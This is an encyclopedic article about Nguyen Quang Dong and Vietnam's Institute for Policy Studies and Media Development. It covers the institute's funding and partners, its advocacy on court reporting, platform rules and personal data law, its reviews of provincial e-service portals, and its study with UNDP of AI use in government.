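# Nguyen Quang Dong and Vietnam's Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development

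## Nguyen Quang Dong's career and the institute he directs

Nguyen Quang Dong is a Vietnamese specialist in governance and public policy who directs the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development (IPS), a policy research institute in Hanoi. IPS studies how Vietnam governs the internet, personal data and online public services. More recently it has also studied how state agencies use artificial intelligence and how the law should treat AI. IPS is small, with seven people on its staff page. It works in a country where the Communist Party is the only legal party and ministries write most of the laws. Most public information about Dong and the institute comes from IPS itself.

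According to his short, two-paragraph official biography in IPS's *Team of experts*, Dong has a master's degree in Governance and Public Policy from the University of Queensland, in Australia, and has recently focused on digital governance and regulation. The biography lists no earlier jobs and no dates. Searches in English, and less thorough ones in Vietnamese, did not find any either, so details of his career before IPS are still missing.

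The date Dong became director is also missing, but he held the post by mid-2023 at the latest, and probably by 2021 or soon after. The first firm date is July 2023, when Patrick Haverman, then deputy head of the Vietnam office of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), greeted him as director in a speech (Haverman (2023), in *First Review of Accessibility and User Friendliness of 63 Provincial E-service Portals*). VietNamNet's *Vietnam's open data ranks higher than Thailand, Laos, East Timor, Cambodia*, an undated news article that cites a World Bank report from 2021, also calls him head of IPS. IPS's write-up of a seminar it held in August 2021 gives him the same title, but IPS posted it in October 2024 and may have used his title at that time.

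The institute's origins are also unclear. The copyright line in IPS's slide deck *Open Data in the Mekong Region* (2025) starts in 2018, while the one on its website says 2021. Neither is a founding document. IPS also says it saw the need for a national data strategy from 2020 onwards, which would mean it existed by that year. No source found so far names a founder, though Dong may have been one.

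### The institute and its parent association

IPS belongs to the Vietnam Digital Communications Association (VDCA), but its descriptions of the relationship differ. Its staff page lists VDCA as the institute's "managing organization", while the footer of its *Publications* lists IPS as a "member" of VDCA. A member joins an association alongside others and can leave it, whereas a managing organization, in Vietnamese administrative usage, oversees a unit and answers to the state for it. The first description is probably the better guide to the institute's legal position, because Vietnamese research groups outside government usually have a parent organization of this kind. IPS's registration papers would show which description is correct, and whether VDCA appoints the director or approves projects, but they have not been found.

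VDCA, the parent of IPS, has ties both to the officials who regulate the internet and to the companies they regulate. VOVNews' *VDT Association makes its debut* reports that members at the founding meeting in Hanoi elected the sitting information minister, Le Doan Hop, as chairman and the editor-in-chief of the online newspaper VietNamNet as his deputy. (The article dates the meeting to 2 March but omits the year; Le was minister from 2007 to 2011.) Nguyen Minh Hong, who chaired VDCA when he and Dong appeared at the same event in July 2023, is a former deputy minister. In April 2025, VDCA signed a cooperation agreement with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body (GSMA, 2025).

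IPS divides its work into digital economy, digital society and digital government. According to IPS's *Field of expertise*, digital economy covers physical infrastructure, such as submarine cables, satellites and data centres, and the rules for search engines, social networks and video services. These rules concern the conditions for doing business, the services' responsibilities, and how competition, copyright and privacy law apply to them. Digital society covers privacy and safety online, the rules for moving personal data across borders, and Vietnam Youth's Policy Initiatives, a forum IPS has run since 2022 to involve young people in policy work. Digital government covers public-sector data, open data (data that anyone may use) and online public services. AI has no heading of its own, though four of the nine titles on the institute's publications list are about it, so the scheme seems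 to predate the institute's work on AI.

The staff are mostly lawyers and policy analysts. Judging by their credentials, Nguyen Duc Lam is the most experienced of Dong's colleagues. Hanoi Times' *Unified national online public service portal needed, evaluation shows* identifies him as the institute's policy advisor. He specialises in constitutional and administrative law, studied philosophy in Kyiv and law in Melbourne, and has consulted for Oxfam, UNDP and two other UN agencies. Nguyen Lan Phuong works on cross-border digital services and internet governance, and founded the youth forum. Huynh Thien Tu specialises in privacy and data protection, lectures in law at a university in Ho Chi Minh City, and is doing a doctorate at Monash University in Australia.

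Tran Thi Tuyet covers technology industry policy and leads the institute's advocacy on individual bills, including the amended Telecommunications Law and the Digital Technology Industry Law. She also holds a research fellowship at the Pacific Forum, an American foreign policy institute, under a programme funded by the US State Department's export control office. The other two researchers, Phung Nhu Quynh and Nguyen Huong Giang, do much of the fieldwork. Quynh works on science policy and responsible AI, and Giang works on public administration and citizens' experience of it.

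IPS says that, under Dong's leadership, it and VDCA have advised the National Assembly, the Ministry of Information and Communications (merged into the Ministry of Science and Technology in March 2025) and other government agencies on digital strategies and on drafting and amending laws. In making this claim, IPS does not specify what the advice was or whether anyone took it.

### Partners and money

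Outside records confirm more of the partnerships than of the advice. Each of the four main partners does something different with the institute:

- UNDP's Vietnam office is the most important. The two have assessed how websites for contact between citizens and government carry out their privacy policies, reviewed the e-service portals of what were then 63 provinces, and studied the public sector's readiness for AI. In UNDP's *AI for Public Good*, IPS is "a local think tank" that partners with UNDP on the AI study. The relationship is closer than that of a client and a contractor, since IPS and UNDP's *First Review of Accessibility and User Friendliness of 63 Provincial E-Service Portals* (2023) lists both organisations as having commissioned the paper.
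- Oxfam in Vietnam brings the audience for training courses, and IPS does the teaching. In January 2024, for instance, Phuong took civil society groups from Oxfam's network through the government's 2023 decree on personal data, explaining both the legal duties and the practical steps for meeting them (IPS (2024)).
- With the Asia Open Data Partnership, a regional network, the link is conferences. IPS counts itself among the organisers of the network's 2021 summit in Hanoi, together with VDCA. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Data defined as new resource for economic and social development* (2021) credits VDCA as host and adds that Vietnam had never held the event before. Tuyet presented Vietnam's data rules at a meeting of the network in April 2025, as IPS's *Data Regulatory Policy Landscape in Vietnam* (2025) reports.
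- The University of Economics Ho Chi Minh City co-hosts academic conferences, and Tu teaches there. The first of these, in November 2023, drew 60 papers and more than 120 participants. Dong was one of three plenary speakers, and the head of the information ministry's data department attended (IPS's *National Academic Conference on 'Personal Data in Vietnam's Digital Economy'* (2023)). A second followed in April 2025, on the economics, law and policy of digital technology.

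No annual accounts or full list of donors turned up for IPS, so its funding can be traced only through individual projects. UNDP paid for the AI study, according to VietnamPlus' *Report flags gaps in Vietnam's AI push in public sector*. Australia's foreign ministry and UNDP jointly funded the 2024 portal review through PAPI, a research programme best known for its yearly survey of how citizens rate their provincial governments, according to UNDP's *Review of 63 Provincial Online Public Service Portals from a User-Centric Perspective*. PAPI's funders since 2018 have been Australia, Ireland and UNDP (UNDP's *New PAPI Report*). The sources mention the Vietnamese state as a sponsor only once, for the 2021 open data summit. None of them states how much IPS received.

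So foreign development money pays for at least two of the institute's large studies, and outsiders cannot tell who pays for the rest. This matters most where IPS takes positions that companies also hold. At the August 2021 seminar on moving personal data across borders, speakers from two industry groups, the Asia Internet Coalition and the Global Data Alliance, warned of the economic cost of restricting data flows, including through rules that force firms to keep data inside a country. Phuong's write-up, IPS's *Cross-Border Personal Data Governance* (2024), ended by recommending that Vietnam reduce such rules. There is no sign that industry paid for the event. Officials from Japan and Singapore also spoke, and people can easily hold this view without a sponsor. Publishing the institute's accounts would still be the simplest way to remove the doubt.

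### Working in a one-party state

Vietnamese policy institutes outside government usually register as science and technology organisations under a body that the state has already approved, such as an association or a university. The parent body gives the institute legal status and gives officials someone to hold responsible.

The best-known attempt to operate without a parent organisation was the Institute of Development Studies, which a group of prominent intellectuals founded in Hanoi in 2007. It presented itself as the country's first independent think tank. In July 2009 the prime minister issued Decision 97, which listed the fields in which private individuals could set up research organisations. The decision also required such organisations to send any criticism of Party or state policy to the responsible authorities, and barred them from publishing it under the organisation's name.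 The institute dissolved itself in September, the day before the decision took effect. Decision 97 suggests that officials wanted policy advice to reach them first and in private, but it is a poor guide to IPS's exact duties today because the National Assembly has rewritten the science law twice since then.

IPS does much of its work by bringing officials together for discussion. Nearly 200 representatives of provincial offices and departments came to the discussion of its 2023 portal review, according to IPS's *Enhance the user-friendliness and policies on promoting e-government services*. A seminar with VDCA that June, at which Dong explained the new data decree, reached 110 state firms, private companies, universities and other organisations (IPS's *Seminar "Preparing for the Implementation of Personal Data Protection Obligations in Vietnam"*). The institute also takes part in ministries'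 consultations on draft laws, which is probably where a small institute has the best chance of changing a clause.

Personal connections must help, although nobody has documented how much. Lam used to work for the Office of the National Assembly, the legislature's permanent staff, at its training centre for deputies and on its journal of legislative studies. Phuong worked in the research department of the Assembly's library during one of its sessions. Between them they know how deputies get their information, which is useful in a legislature that mostly works on bills written elsewhere.

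The other channel is the press. IPS reports a network of more than 400 journalists, over 30 policy events, and more than 300 pieces of analysis and commentary. These totals are undated and don't show what effect the work had. IPS also writes for specialist readers. *Improving user-friendliness and accessibility of e-services for everyone*, an article by IPS and UNDP in Vietnam Law Magazine, presents their portal findings to people who work with Vietnamese law.

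Public criticism carries legal risk. Article 117 of the Penal Code punishes making or spreading material against the state with five to twelve years in prison, and up to twenty in the most serious cases. Article 331, on "abusing democratic freedoms" to infringe the interests of the state or of others, allows up to seven years. Both are loosely worded. Security officials treat "cybersecurity" as covering what people write about the Party as well as attacks on networks, which puts an institute that studies internet policy close to a sensitive subject. The room for debate has not been growing either. Nguyen and Luong (2023), in *What Drives Vietnam's Tightened Public Sphere?*, took the tightening as given and asked what caused it.

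Dong and IPS can still criticize how the state does its job within those limits. IPS's portal reviews rate government websites province by province. When Dong presented the AI study in March 2025, the state news agency reported its unflattering findings about public-sector projects under a headline about gaps. He has gone somewhat further on the courts. IPS reproduces a press item with a headline calling limits on recording and filming hearings a violation of journalists' right to report. In it, Dong makes the practical argument that reporters who can use recordings will give readers more accurate accounts of a trial. Most of what IPS has published under his direction similarly criticizes rules on grounds that an official could accept.

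## Work on media, personal data and online public services

### Court reporting and online platforms

Dong disagreed with the courts over a bill to revise the law that organises Vietnam's courts. The Supreme People's Court proposed that journalists could record sound or pictures only while a trial opened and while the judges announced their sentence or other decisions, and only with the presiding judge's consent. To record anyone else in the room, they would need that person's consent too. A 2022 ordinance already set fines of up to 15 million dong (about $640) for recording a trial without the presiding judge's consent, VOA reported at the time. At several high-profile trials, court staff let reporters bring only pens and paper, and sat them in a press room to follow the hearing on a screen.

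Dong gave his reasons in a press article from about April 2024, which the institute has reposted in translation as *The limitation on recording and filming in court hearings is a violation* (2024). He argued that the bill took away rights journalists already had, because the Press Law and two of the procedural codes let them report the "developments" of a public trial. He also argued that defendants have a right to a fair trial, and that the public has to monitor this through the press. The chief justice, Nguyen Hoa Binh, had said that cameras could distract judges, prosecutors and lawyers. Dong replied that the courts should train judges to keep their composure, and that the bill should do more than protect "the narrow interests of the judiciary".

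The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because a right to report on a trial doesn't obviously include a right to record it. The fair-trial argument is better, but it supports sound recording more than filming, since reporters mostly need an accurate record of what people said. Dong's quoted remarks also don't address the privacy of witnesses and other participants, which is probably the hardest objection to free recording. His own writing on personal data strongly emphasizes consent.

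The outcome was a compromise. In February 2024 the Vietnam Journalists Association asked the National Assembly's standing committee to let reporters record trials from beginning to end. In May several deputies also called for more open rules (Báo Hải Dương's *National Assembly delegates propose to be more open with the press*, 2024). The Assembly passed the law on 24 June with 94.25% of votes in favour (Vietnam Law Magazine's *Legislature adopts revised Law on Organization of People's Courts*). It allows sound recording of whole hearings but limits video to the opening and the announcement of judgments and decisions (Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Law on organisation of People's Courts sails through legislature*). Both still require the consent of the presiding judge and the people concerned. No source links the change to Dong, and the journalists' association was the more powerful lobby.

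The Supreme People's Court has since tightened the practical rules. A circular issued on 30 May 2026 bars trial participants, including lawyers, from bringing in electronic devices or recording without the presiding judge's permission (The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam’s Supreme Court Bans Laptops, Lawyers Push Back* (2026)). In March, an official of the journalists' association had objected that the draft would also shut out reporters who have an employer's letter instead of a press card (Phạm, *Need to unify regulations on press operations at court sessions*). So the judge's discretion matters about as much as it did before the 2024 law.

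IPS's *4.0 and the test of managing Facebook, Netflix, Spotify* (2024) reposts an article that Dong seems to have written in late 2018 or 2019. (If the signature under it is original, he was already at the institute then.) The information ministry was amending its decree on radio and television, and Dong objected that it was treating internet services like traditional broadcasters. He pointed out that television rules would subject a company like Netflix to quotas of Vietnamese films, set times for certain content, and compulsory translation. He argued that the government should first work out what harm a new service does and whether existing law can deal with it. He also insisted that foreign platforms had to pay tax.

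In September 2024 he returned to the subject with Nguyen Lan Phuong in *Promoting the Digital Economy*, which discusses intermediary digital services, such as search engines, app stores, social networks and data centres, that carry, store or find material made by other people. Decree 72 of 2013, then the main regulation on online information, classed search engines and app stores as providers of information, which gave them duties similar to those of a content provider. A draft replacement added a duty to monitor what users post. Dong and Phuong counted 11 legal documents setting business conditions for these services and 26 governing their activities. Agencies interpret these documents differently; the Copyright Office treats search engines and social networks as intermediaries, while the information ministry's broadcasting authority treats them as publishers.

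Dong and Phuong's main legal argument was that the draft contradicted the Telecommunications Law of 2023, which forbids companies to monitor users' information unless the law requires it. That exception, however, may cover a duty imposed by decree. They wanted the government to amend the Information Technology Law of 2006 so that intermediaries would not automatically be liable for users' posts or have to police them in advance. For problems such as fake news and hate speech, they proposed co-regulation, in which the state would set principles and companies would write and enforce their own codes, as happens under Australia's Online Safety Act.

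Dong and Phuong acknowledge that the ministry might resist their proposal because it wants politically sensitive material taken down quickly. In the second half of 2023, the Vietnamese government sent Google 417 removal requests, 93% of them related to criticism of the government, according to Freedom House. Company codes that had to comply with Vietnamese law would presumably cover such criticism too. Dong and Phuong do not address this problem or discuss the draft's proposal to let only users with verified identities post on social media.

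The government issued the replacement, Decree 147, on 9 November 2024, less than seven weeks after their article appeared. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins describes it as stricter for both foreign and Vietnamese services, including in its rules on content (*A Closer Look at Vietnam's Decree 147 on Internet Services*, 2025). Its general direction was the opposite of what Dong and Phuong wanted. The ministry had put the draft out for consultation in July 2023, so an article in September 2024 was unlikely to change much.

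### Personal data

IPS advocated personal data policies that the government was already moving towards. The institute says it called for a national data strategy in 2020, to accompany the government's digital transformation programme and laws on personal data. The government approved such a strategy in February 2024. IPS also took part in the 2021 open data summit and held policy discussions on public-sector and health data.

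Dong set out what he wanted from the law in an article that the institute has reposted as IPS's *Urgent completion of personal data legal framework* (2024). He wrote it while Vietnam's first decree on personal data was still a draft, after someone had offered 17 gigabytes of Vietnamese citizens' data for sale on a hacking forum. The existing provisions, he noted, were vague and scattered across 17 legal documents. He asked for two things:

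- People should control data about themselves. They should be able to give or refuse consent, know when someone processes or shares their data, see and correct it, restrict its use, and have it deleted. After a breach they should be able to complain and get compensation.
- The law should separate the *data controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, from the *data processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Each would then answer for its own part.

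Dong also wanted changes to the draft to ease the burden on businesses. A call on the same page for a full law on personal data seems to come from Truong Thanh Duc, a lawyer featured in a sidebar, rather than from Dong.

Between March and May 2022, IPS and UNDP reviewed the government websites and e-service portals of all 63 provinces, plus the apps of 50 provinces, against 17 indicators. The researchers describe the results in *Greater attention to online personal data protection needed to win public trust*, published in Vietnam Law Magazine. Four of the 63 government websites and three of the 63 e-service portals had published a privacy policy. So had 32 of the 50 apps, apparently because Google and Apple require a policy before they will list an app.

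Most of the 39 policies were poor. Only one, for the app of Hau Giang province, correctly named the provincial People's Committee (the province's executive) as the body responsible for the data. Fifteen of the app policies called the responsible party only "We". The apps of Can Tho and Quang Nam gave the same contact address, which suggests that one had copied the other. The most telling test may have been the 130 emails the researchers sent asking for access to personal data or changes to it, because a policy on a website is little evidence of how officials actually handle data. They got nine replies (VietNamNet's *Personal information needs more protection in Vietnam*). Dong told the same outlet that no organisation in Vietnam officially researched the losses caused by data leaks.

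IPS and UNDP thought the law was partly to blame. It dealt mainly with data security, or defending government systems against outsiders, and said much less about privacy, which concerns what the government itself may do with people's data. They recommended a clearer definition and classification of personal data, a distinction between data controllers and processors, and a named contact for citizens in each province. They also wanted sanctions and compensation when state agencies broke the rules, and a model privacy policy from the information ministry for the provinces.

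Much of the general framework they asked for is now law. Decree 13/2023, Vietnam's first comprehensive regulation on personal data, took effect on 1 July 2023. The Personal Data Protection Law followed on 1 January 2026 and is the first full statute on the subject, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Protection & Privacy 2027* (2025). Both grant the main rights on Dong's list and distinguish controllers from processors. The law, as reproduced in HRSpring's *Văn bản pháp luật*, also defines a third category for bodies that do both. Both the decree and the law classify data as basic or sensitive, but the legal scholar Đinh (2025), in *Pháp luật về bảo vệ dữ liệu cá nhân ở Việt Nam*, still finds the sensitive category unclear and people's rights incompletely protected.

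None of these sources credits IPS with the result, and the Ministry of Public Security had already put the rights to consent and deletion into its draft when Dong wrote in favour of them. The distinction between controllers and processors is also standard in European data law, so the ministry could easily have found it there. IPS's more original contribution was probably its evidence about provincial governments, because public debate had mostly concerned companies and criminals who traded in data.

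IPS wanted companies to be accountable for the data they send abroad and governments to cooperate, instead of having rules that keep data in Vietnam. Part of its case was that Vietnam was among the ten countries with the most cross-border data, and that its flows had grown faster than any other Asian country's between 2001 and 2019. The new rules partly match IPS's position, since they allow companies to send personal data abroad but require them to file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security.

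The training with Oxfam was the practical side of this work and taught journalists and civil society groups about privacy and digital safety. Civil society groups hold data about other people, so the new duties apply to them too.

### The portal reviews

Provincial governments' websites changed more slowly than the law. Da Nang, Gia Lai and Thua Thien-Hue were the only provinces whose e-service portals had privacy policies in 2022, and they were still the only three when IPS and UNDP reviewed the portals again in 2023. This time IPS and UNDP studied the portals as a whole, to see whether an ordinary person could find a service, apply for it and get the result without going to a government office.

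The first review ran from October 2022 to August 2023. One group of testers consisted of regular users, and the other of people with disabilities and people from ethnic minorities. They judged each portal on its search and information tools, its handling of an online application, and its interface. As a test case, they applied for a criminal record certificate, which Vietnamese people often need for jobs. The researchers also analysed 200 comments users had posted on the national portal.

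Many of the faults were basic. On 36 portals the search tool was missing from the homepage, and on 25 a misspelled word produced no results. For the certificate, 26 portals required applicants who had uploaded copies to submit the original documents as well. Pages loaded much more slowly on phones than on computers; their average scores were 31.4 and 56.1 out of 100, respectively. Some users complained that officials created unnecessary difficulties in order to ask for bribes.

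Vietnam Law Magazine reports that the review also found all 63 portals hard for visually impaired people to use. Blind users generally rely on a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, which works properly only if the page is built for it. The researchers checked six basic criteria from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0, an international standard, and no portal met all six. A portal that failed one criterion was counted with those that failed all six, so the finding shows that every province had something to fix, but not how many portals a blind person could use with some effort.

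Dong, his colleague Nguyen Duc Lam and others changed the scoring for the second review, *Đánh giá 63 Cổng Dịch vụ công cấp tỉnh* (2024). Seven research assistants, including three members of the Vietnam Blind Association, tested the portals. They rated each portal as good, average or failing on nine criteria, which covered the interface, guidance before an application, help during it, and users' rights. Officials from the information ministry and the Government Office commented on a draft, along with a National Assembly deputy. This gave the government some chance to soften the report, but the results are still unflattering.

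No portal was good on more than half of the nine criteria, and the best, from the northern province of Phu Tho, was good on four. Poorer provinces such as Lai Chau and Tra Vinh did better than Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which were average, so money and technology did not explain the differences. Sixty portals failed on personal data and privacy, about a year after Decree 13 took effect.

Thirty-nine portals failed on access for disabled people. Ramla Khalidi, UNDP's representative in Vietnam, said that more portals were accessible than in 2023 (UNDP's *Improving Online Public Administrative Service Delivery with Digital Governance Mindset* (2024)). There probably was progress, but the drop from 63 to 39 doesn't measure it, because the 63 portals had missed at least one of six criteria, while the 39 had received a failing grade.

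The best-known figure from IPS's *Assessment of 63 provincial and municipal public service portals* (2024) appears in a headline, which states that people submitted only 17% of applications online. UNDP attributes the figure to the National Digital Transformation Committee, a government body, so it did not come from the review's testing. As of July 2024, online submissions for provincial procedures that people could complete entirely online made up 17% of total requests. UNDP does not make clear whether the total covers only those procedures or all of them. The figure counts applications rather than people. In the 2023 PAPI survey, 7.6% of citizens said they had used a provincial portal for paperwork.

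Online use does not seem to have been growing. In 2023 IPS gave a rate of 18% for the first seven months of 2022. This figure and the 17% both come from official statistics, but they may not count the same thing. Even 17% probably overstates how many people could use the services by themselves, because civil servants often filled in the forms for them. Dong and his co-authors also warned that usage targets could lead local officials to report false rates.

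Lam, who presented the results, put much of the blame on the procedures behind the websites. They involved too many layers of approval and required unnecessary documents, and most provinces had copied the paper process online without changing it. The report recommended cutting steps before moving a procedure online and reusing data the state already held, so that people would not have to enter it again. It also proposed a single national portal in the longer term, perhaps by 2030, like those of South Korea, Britain and Australia.

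The government moved to a single portal much sooner. On 1 July 2025 provinces stopped running their own portal interfaces, and all online services moved to the national one. The change was part of a wider reorganisation that merged the 63 provinces into 34 and abolished the district level of government. That reorganisation explains the timing better than anything IPS wrote, even if the institute had been right about the direction. For the third review, IPS and UNDP re-examined the provincial portals for good practices to keep and faults that the national portal should not repeat (IPS's *2025 Review of Provincial E-Service Portals from a User Perspective* (2025)). They published it in November 2025, nearly five months after the switch, so any faults already carried over would have to be fixed on a working system.

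## How the institute turned to AI: the study of government agencies

The institute's earliest known piece on AI is an article from 29 February 2024 about policy for responsible AI. In the summary on its activities page, IPS describes responsible AI as identifying and addressing the risks that AI poses in different sectors, such as education, labour and the environment. It adds that each sector needs several measures that work together. IPS presumably goes sector by sector because the danger depends on how AI is used. The same language model could mark school essays and sort job applications, but a teacher can correct a bad mark, while rejected applicants might never learn that the decision was automated. IPS names no particular measures in the summary and does not say who should take them.

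IPS returned to AI several times that year. An item it posted on 27 September 2024 describes how the southern province of Tay Ninh used AI to collect and process citizens' petitions, and lists the lack of money, law and good data as obstacles. The text may be older, since IPS posted at least four other items that day. It also mentions collaboration with UNDP on the AIRA programme, probably an earlier name for the Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA). On 6 November, IPS held a seminar on reliable AI with the University of Economics Ho Chi Minh City. Five days later, UNDP wrote on its blog that it was conducting AILA with IPS.

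The sources suggest that AILA grew out of the institute's data and portal studies and its partnership with UNDP. UNDP funded the study and contributed expertise through its Chief Digital Office. The framework was UNDP's, so UNDP probably chose the subject and then turned to a partner it already knew. The study also dealt with problems that IPS had met before, such as agencies that do not share data.

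The February 2024 article fits this explanation less well, because its examples have little to do with government data or websites. No statement by Dong or IPS about why they turned to AI has been found. ChatGPT had been out for more than a year when the article appeared, and an institute that studied internet policy would have had reason to look at AI anyway.

### One study or two

The institute's library lists two reports on AI in the public sector. *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) is dated 18 April, a week after the same report appeared on UNDP's site. *A Quick Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Government Agencies in Vietnam* (2025) is dated 17 October. AILA covers everything the government does about AI, including its support for companies and its ethical rules, whereas the Quick Review covers only state agencies' own use of AI.

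The two reports almost certainly share their research, though. IPS conducted the Quick Review with UNDP in 2024, when AILA was also under way, and both relied on more than 30 interviews with central and local agencies, companies and AI experts. The October date is misleading, because by 21 April UNDP (2025) had already uploaded a Vietnamese file whose name means "quick review of AI applications in Vietnamese state agencies". Most likely IPS did one round of interviews, which it and UNDP used for two reports, a broad one that followed UNDP's framework and a narrower one about the agencies. The launch on 18 March 2025 used AILA's name, but the speakers talked mostly about state agencies, so it probably covered both reports.

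### What the researchers found

AILA assesses how ready the Vietnamese state is to benefit from AI and limit its harms. UNDP divides the assessment by the government's roles. As a user, the government adopts AI in its own offices and services. As an enabler, it provides the strategies, laws, standards and infrastructure that others need to develop AI. The published report adds the role of "ethical guardian".

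Thirty-odd interviews are enough to identify obstacles to AI projects, but not to measure how common each one is. Accounts of the study omit how the researchers chose the interviewees and how many came from companies. This matters a little because companies that sell AI to the state would gain from some of the recommendations.

*Dữ liệu và hạ tầng số* (Nguyễn and Vũ, 2025), by Dong's colleague Nguyen Lan Phuong and a co-author from a science journal, gives the most detailed account of the data problem. It draws on interviews at central and local agencies, probably the ones for AILA. Nguyễn and Vũ write that agencies hold a great deal of specialised data, but it is scattered, and agencies share little of it with each other. Ministries that run their own offices down to the local level are especially closed. Much of the data needs cleaning before anyone can train a model on it, and many older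 records exist only on paper.

Computing was also a problem. Nguyễn and Vũ estimate that more powerful AI would need equipment that uses three to four times as much power as agencies' present infrastructure. Hardware also now goes out of date within one or two years, instead of three to five. Some agencies borrow capacity from large companies such as Viettel, the military-owned telecoms group, and FPT, but these companies usually offer standard packages that may not suit an agency's work. The article's figures on national capacity are doubtful, because it puts all of Vietnam's data centres at just over 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 but Viettel's 14 centres alone at 87.

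On staff, money and rules, UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) gives the main findings:

- The public sector has few AI experts and relies heavily on private companies. Do Thanh Huyen, a UNDP policy analyst, blamed leaders' poor understanding of AI for low investment in people and infrastructure, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's ministry revamps AI strategy to enhance public sector efficiency*.
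- The state budget is limited, and the rules for spending it make AI projects hard to fund. UNDP's early findings from November 2024 also mention investors, who preferred consumer products to the kind of AI that organisations buy.
- Vietnam had a national AI strategy but incomplete laws and technical standards, especially on data management and ethics.

The researchers made five recommendations. The government should:

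1. invest in data, computing and training for its staff;
2. set clear rules on accountability, ethics, risk and privacy;
3. work with companies and research institutes to develop AI for public services;
4. open up more data and connect agencies' systems;
5. monitor AI systems and assess their impact, so that they are fair and transparent and protect privacy.

These recommendations are sensible, but they would suit most governments. The advice on what kind of AI to build is more useful. According to UNDP, narrow AI for a particular sector is cheap, easy to control and able to use existing data, while basic research and large models need much more money and computing power. Nguyễn and Vũ favour simple tools for now, such as assistants for officials and programs that help review documents. They would leave forest fire and landslide warnings until agencies have more data and computing power.

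That choice leaves out a middle option: adapting a large model that someone else has trained and released. This would cost far less than training one from scratch. But some Vietnamese developers objected to foreign models for reasons other than cost. In VietNamNet's *Four Vietnamese language virtual assistants developed by tech firms*, Tran Manh Quan of Viettel argued that Vietnam needed its own "clean" model because it could not control what other models had learned from the internet.

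The public accounts of the launch are weakest on surveillance. VietnamPlus, the Vietnam News Agency's website, lists facial recognition for security among the successes, and The Hanoi Times gives AI in Tay Ninh's surveillance cameras as an example of adoption. The researchers found that agencies paid too little attention to the risks of AI, but none of these accounts discusses what happens when the police can identify people in public, an obvious question in a country that imprisons critics of the state.

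### The 87% and 70% figures

The most striking numbers from the launch are the least reliable. VietnamPlus reported that, according to the study, 87% of public-sector projects using AI were dormant and 70% of surveyed businesses and organisations rated their AI efforts as minimally effective. It did not explain where the numbers came from or how many projects and organisations they covered. UNDP and The Hanoi Times left both numbers out of their accounts of the event, as did Viet Nam News' *Vietnam accelerates AI adoption in public sector with strategic policy push* (2025), which is odd if the researchers had found anything so dramatic. Neither number has been traced to the text of the study, so it is unclear whether IPS made these claims.

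The interviews could hardly have produced these figures. To conclude that 87% of projects were dormant, the researchers would have needed a definition of "dormant" and either a list of projects or a fair sample. None of the accounts mentions any of these, or any survey apart from the interviews. In Nguyễn and Vũ's article, 87% appears only as the share of agencies and localities that had issued lists or plans for open data (75 of them).

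Both numbers resemble well-known ones about companies' use of AI. Built In's *Why Nearly 90% of Machine Learning Projects Fail* cites a 2019 report by the technology site VentureBeat that nearly 90% of machine learning models never reach production; VentureBeat's headline figure was 87%. *Why Most Companies Are Failing at Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 2,500 executives that year and found that seven in ten companies saw little or no impact from AI. A speaker at the launch may have quoted these figures as background, and the reporter may have mistaken them for findings about Vietnam. There is no proof of this, but unless the original data turn up, the 87% is not good evidence about Vietnamese government projects.

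### Dong's advice and the virtual assistant for judges

At the launch Dong said that AI could help the public sector make policy, work more efficiently and deliver better services. He said each agency therefore had to identify its own problem, choose AI that suited it, and check whether the organisation was ready before planning how to introduce it. *Phát triển ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo trong khu vực công* (2025), a Vietnamese account on the Ba Ria–Vung Tau provincial website BAVUTEX, reports that he called the problem a *bài toán*, which normally means a problem in mathematics. Under the study's roadmap, an agency should likewise identify the right problem first, then test a solution in a controlled setting and adjust it, and expand it only after it has worked.

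At the launch, Nguyen Duc Lam presented the virtual assistant for judges as a success. Viettel developed it, and the Supreme People's Court began piloting it in 2022. Judges can use it to find laws, precedents and similar cases, get guidance on a legal situation, plan their work on a case and keep track of deadlines. It also helps them prepare judgments for publication on the court's website. Lam said it used traditional AI models from before ChatGPT. By mid-2024 it held 173,206 legal documents, 27,610 answers to legal questions and 1.4 million judgments.

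Lam also said that the assistant cut judges' workload by up to 30%, a figure that was already 18 months old. The earliest source found for it is BAVUTEX's *Viettel thử nghiệm thành công Trợ lý ảo pháp luật* (2023), a September article about the end of a trial that lasted more than a year. VietNamNet attributes the claim to Viettel. Neither source explains how the workload was measured. VietNamNet's other figures inspire little confidence, since it reports that 99% of users praised the assistant's usefulness while 5.22% were dissatisfied.

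The usage figures also make a 30% saving across the whole court system hard to believe. In August 2023 the assistant had more than 12,000 accounts and received 5,000 to 6,000 queries a day, or about one query per account every two days. VietNamNet's *AI's growing impact on Vietnam* reports that judges were using it 10,000 to 15,000 times a day by June 2024. That is still only about once a day per account, if the number of accounts had stayed the same. Looking something up once a day is unlikely to save almost a third of a person's working time. Preparing judgments for publication might save more, but the sources do not give separate figures for the two tasks.

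A narrower claim is more plausible. Judges at the district court of Cai Be, in the Mekong Delta, reported that their *administrative* work had fallen by 30%, according to VietNamNet's *Virtual assistants to revolutionize Vietnam's public administration*. For instance, publishing a judgment took them seconds instead of hours, though in Lam's version it took a few minutes instead of a day. This evidence is still only self-reported by the judges of one court.

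VietNamNet also credits the assistant with improving judgments at Cai Be, where the share of cases overturned or changed because of a judge's own error fell from 0.35% in 2023 to 0.21% in the first half of 2024. Judges there handle 131 cases a year on average, so for a court with ten judges this would be a drop from four or five such cases a year to about three, which could easily be chance.

The court chose its problem well by the roadmap's standards. The judges at Cai Be had nearly twice the standard workload, much of the work was repetitive, and the court already had the judgments the assistant needed. Nguyễn and Vũ also praise the assistant for needing little computing power.

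The testing was less convincing. A year was long enough, but by August 2023 every judge and court official had an account, which left nobody to compare them with. The court could have introduced the assistant in some districts first and compared how long judges there and elsewhere spent on each case. It could also have asked lawyers to check a sample of the answers, because saving time doesn't help if the assistant gives judges the wrong precedent. No such results have turned up.

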